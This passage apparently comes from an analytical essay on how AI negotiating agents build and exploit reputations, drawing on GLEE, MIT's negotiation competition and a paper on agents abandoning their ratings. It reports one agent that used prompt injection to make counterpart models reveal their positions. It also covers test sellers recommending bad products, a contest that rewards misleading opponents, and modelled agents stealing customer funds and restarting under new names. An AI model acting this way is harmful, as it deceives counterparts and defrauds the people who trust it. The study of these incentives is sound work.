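The revision history shows how an opponent can change while keeping its name. It covers 725 revisions, including experimental ones that never played. In one early game, the agent refused 44 percent of the pot in round one, then accepted the same share in round seven. Refusing had gained nothing, so the next version accepted 43 percent or more through round six. A later version gave in to opponents that kept offering about 45 percent. Later still, a rule of this kind went live, was withdrawn, and returned with an added safeguard.

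One revision removed a rule that let the agent accept an offer because the opponent's message called it final. Any opponent can write that message, whether or not it is true, so the rule had rewarded opponents simply for making the claim.

Arnold's agent inferred an opponent's patience from the share the opponent asked for, and a single unusual demand could make the agent turn a fair opening into a large concession. Arnold made the early estimates more cautious. In simulations, however, switching off the opponent models in bargaining barely changed the average score, which was 0.238 with them and 0.234 without.

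Deception makes inference even harder. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* page, the 2026 contest rewards agents both for the deals they make and for misleading their opponents. An agent built for this contest would have good reason to refuse some offers it would otherwise accept.

### Warmth and toughness in MIT's competition

In GLEE, a firm agent could usually still reach a deal later. In an earlier competition run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tough agents more often ended up with no deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 180,098 negotiations in that competition, between agents designed by 278 participants from over 40 countries.

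Participants wrote instructions for a language model and tested them on the sale of a used lamp. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three role-plays. These were a price negotiation over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and in the last two the sides could trade concessions on several terms. The organizers scored agents on their own gains, the joint gains, the counterpart's impression and the number of turns they took.

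GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents earned more on average across all negotiations because they reached more deals. But among negotiations that ended in a deal on the rental or job contract, they earned fewer points than cold agents.

Dominant agents reached fewer deals but got better terms in the deals they reached. Counting negotiations that ended without a deal, they still claimed more value in the price negotiation, but they had no significant advantage in the contract negotiations. The price result is possible because better terms can outweigh lost deals. For example, a tough seller that takes 60 percent of the gain and reaches a deal 80 percent of the time would average 48 percent of the available gain, while a softer seller that takes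 50 percent and reaches a deal 90 percent of the time would average 45 percent.

In Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Vaccaro says that "cold or ruthless" agents tended to do worse. This fits the data if "ruthless" means unfriendly as well as tough. An agent can refuse a low offer politely, and the figures suggest that it should. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and so keeps negotiating anyway.

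Participants chose their agents' instructions themselves, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways. The negotiations were also separate, so ending one without a deal couldn't lead to a better offer in a later one. The competition therefore measures how toughness helps and hurts an agent within a single negotiation, but not the later benefit of a reputation for refusing.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages for the other side's model to follow. The commands made counterparts reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent then pressed for the terms they had disclosed. An opponent may therefore be able to read a policy that its owner considers hidden. The leak would hurt a responder that would accept low offers, but it might help one that refuses them.

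### What buyers learn from being misled

GLEE's third game, persuasion, tests reputation more directly. In each of 20 rounds, a seller offers a product at a fixed price. The seller knows whether the product is good, and the buyer decides whether to trust the seller's recommendation. Galat and Rizoiu's four test agents always recommended good products. In 7,391 games, the agents randomly varied how often they also recommended bad ones.

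Sellers that recommended every product made sales in 78 percent of first rounds, but by round six their rate had fallen to 46 percent, the same as for honest sellers. Over the whole game, recommending everything raised sales from 61 to 81 percent of the maximum when buying every product would benefit the buyer on average. When buying everything would lose the buyer money, recommending everything lowered sales by about 7 percentage points.

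Remembering sellers' past dishonesty was useful. Arnold's agent at first gave another chance to sellers it had stopped trusting. In a sample of 102 games, only 4 percent of purchases from these sellers were good, compared with 76 percent of purchases from trusted sellers.

These buyers were judging a seller's honesty, so the results are only indirect evidence about refused offers. Agents in this pool did respond to a counterpart's record when the same two were paired for 20 rounds and each purchase revealed whether the seller had been honest. A proposer learns less from a refused offer, because it may not know why the responder refused.

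### When abandoning a reputation pays

An agent's owner can copy it, retrain it or start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that provides a service and gets more business as its ratings improve and its record grows longer. In each period, the agent can either work honestly or take some of the money its customers have entrusted to it and restart with a damaged or new identity.

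Write v for the business the agent handles in a period, f for its fee per dollar, and θ for the fraction of that business it could steal. Restarting costs K directly, and β is the discount factor. Leaving out the cost of good service, the agent compares

honest work: f × v + β × (future value of the reputation it keeps)

abandonment: θ × v − K + β × (future value of the new identity)

Suppose an established agent handles $1,000 per period, earns a 10 percent fee and could steal 60 percent. If β is 0.95, honest work earns $100 per period indefinitely, which has a present value of $2,000. After stealing, the agent gets no business for some time and then returns to its old level. The table assumes that restarting has no direct cost and that the agent stays honest afterwards.

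| Periods without business | Stolen now | Value of later business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | $1,900 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $600 | $1,629 | $2,229 |
| 6 | $600 | $1,397 | $1,997 |
| 12 | $600 | $1,027 | $1,627 |

Reputation keeps this agent honest only if rebuilding it takes at least six periods. With a three-period wait, charging $300 for a new identity would also be enough, since abandoning the old one would then be worth $1,929. But the same charge wouldn't stop an agent with ten times the business, which would gain $21,990 by stealing and only $20,000 by staying honest. Gatta and colleagues prove more generally that a better reputation can be more tempting to abandon, because customers entrust the agent with more money.

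A deposit that grows with the agent's business avoids this problem. If the agent lost a deposit equal to 20 percent of the business it handled, stealing would net $400 and a four-period wait would be enough. But the deposit also ties up the honest agent's money, which makes honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues also show that an agent has more reason to cheat if it can keep its old name and much of its standing afterwards than if it must start from nothing.

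A responder with a reputation for refusing low offers can gain from acting against it only by accepting a low offer, and it has to wait for someone to make one. Accepting $2 earns it $2, but each later proposer that hears of it may offer $2 instead of $5. The gain is small compared with what a trusted service provider could steal.

Identities that are easy to replace cause more trouble when soft responders change theirs to hide their records. Take the earlier population of 80 firm and 20 soft responders, in which a $3 offer earned the proposer slightly less than an even split. Suppose every soft responder takes a new name after each deal, while only one firm responder in 20 is new. Of the 24 responders without a record, 20 are soft. The 24 accept $3 offers about 86 percent of the time, so a proposer expects $6.02 from such an offer and will offer $3 to anyone with a new name. The soft responders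 gain little by hiding, and the four firm newcomers get low offers until they build a record.

### What a record of refusals would need

Some of the infrastructure for agent reputations already exists. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain. The standard defines separate registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback, and proofs about an agent's behaviour or the system it runs on. A related standard, ERC-8183, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work.

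These systems track what happens after two parties agree to a deal. If the responder rejects an offer, the proposer has bought nothing and may have no feedback to leave. To learn from a refusal, proposers need information other than this post-deal feedback.

| Information in the record | What proposers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| A lasting identity linked to an owner | Whether a new name hides an old record |
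| Every offer and answer, including failed deals | How often the responder accepts offers of that size |
| The available gain and each side's alternatives | Whether the responder refused an unfair share or an unprofitable deal |
| Whether bargaining could continue | Whether the responder risked the whole deal or only a delay |
| The version of the model and its instructions | Whether the answers still describe the current policy |

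Both sides might have to keep some of this information confidential, especially their alternatives to a deal. But even a rough indication of the gain available from a deal would make a refusal easier to interpret.

A responder could also fake a record of refusals. Its owner could set up a second agent, have it offer $1 a hundred times, and have the first agent refuse every time without losing a real deal. Gatta and colleagues warn that one owner may use several identities to create artificial activity in this way. The identity registry wouldn't necessarily expose this, because it records which blockchain address controls an agent but doesn't have to show who owns that address. Proposers should therefore rely mainly on refusals of offers from established counterparts with different owners.

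A responder that refuses at random could make its record much more informative. Before an offer arrives, the responder would commit to a secret random number by publishing the number's hash. The proposer would send another random number with the offer, and the two numbers would determine whether the responder accepts. The responder would then reveal its secret number so that anyone could check the answer against its published acceptance curve.

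Suppose a responder claims to accept $4 offers 83.2 percent of the time but actually accepts 90 percent, which makes such offers profitable for the proposer. Over 50 offers, its acceptance rate would probably be about 1.3 standard errors above the published rate, too little to prove the claim false. If the random draws behind its decisions could be checked, there is a 97 percent chance that it would accept at least one offer when the draw required a refusal, and one such case would expose it. None of the GLEE agents described here used a system like this.

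The check applies only to answers the responder has already given. The responder's owner could change its instructions before the next deal, so the record also has to show when the policy changes. Even an honest owner may report the policy incorrectly. For about 32 hours, a setting that should have kept Milton's policy fixed in the negotiation game had no effect, and Milton used the test agents' randomized policy in some games. Galat and Rizoiu found the error by comparing what Milton did with what they had designed it to do.

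Srivastava and Aglan made a similar comparison for their rule-based agent. They ran its final code on the recorded positions and reproduced 139,071 of 139,072 logged decisions, excluding random moves. An outside auditor could check a declared version the same way, but would need the logs. Srivastava and Aglan withhold theirs because they contain other participants' messages, and Fu and colleagues say they can't redistribute theirs either. A public record could leave out the messages and keep only the offers, answers and version numbers.

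Owners also have unequal reasons to announce changes to their agents. If an agent with a firm record becomes softer, its owner would prefer that proposers didn't find out. If a soft agent becomes firm, its owner wants everyone to know, but the owner of an agent that is still soft could make the same announcement. Proposers would have reason to believe either owner only if somebody else could confirm which version was running.
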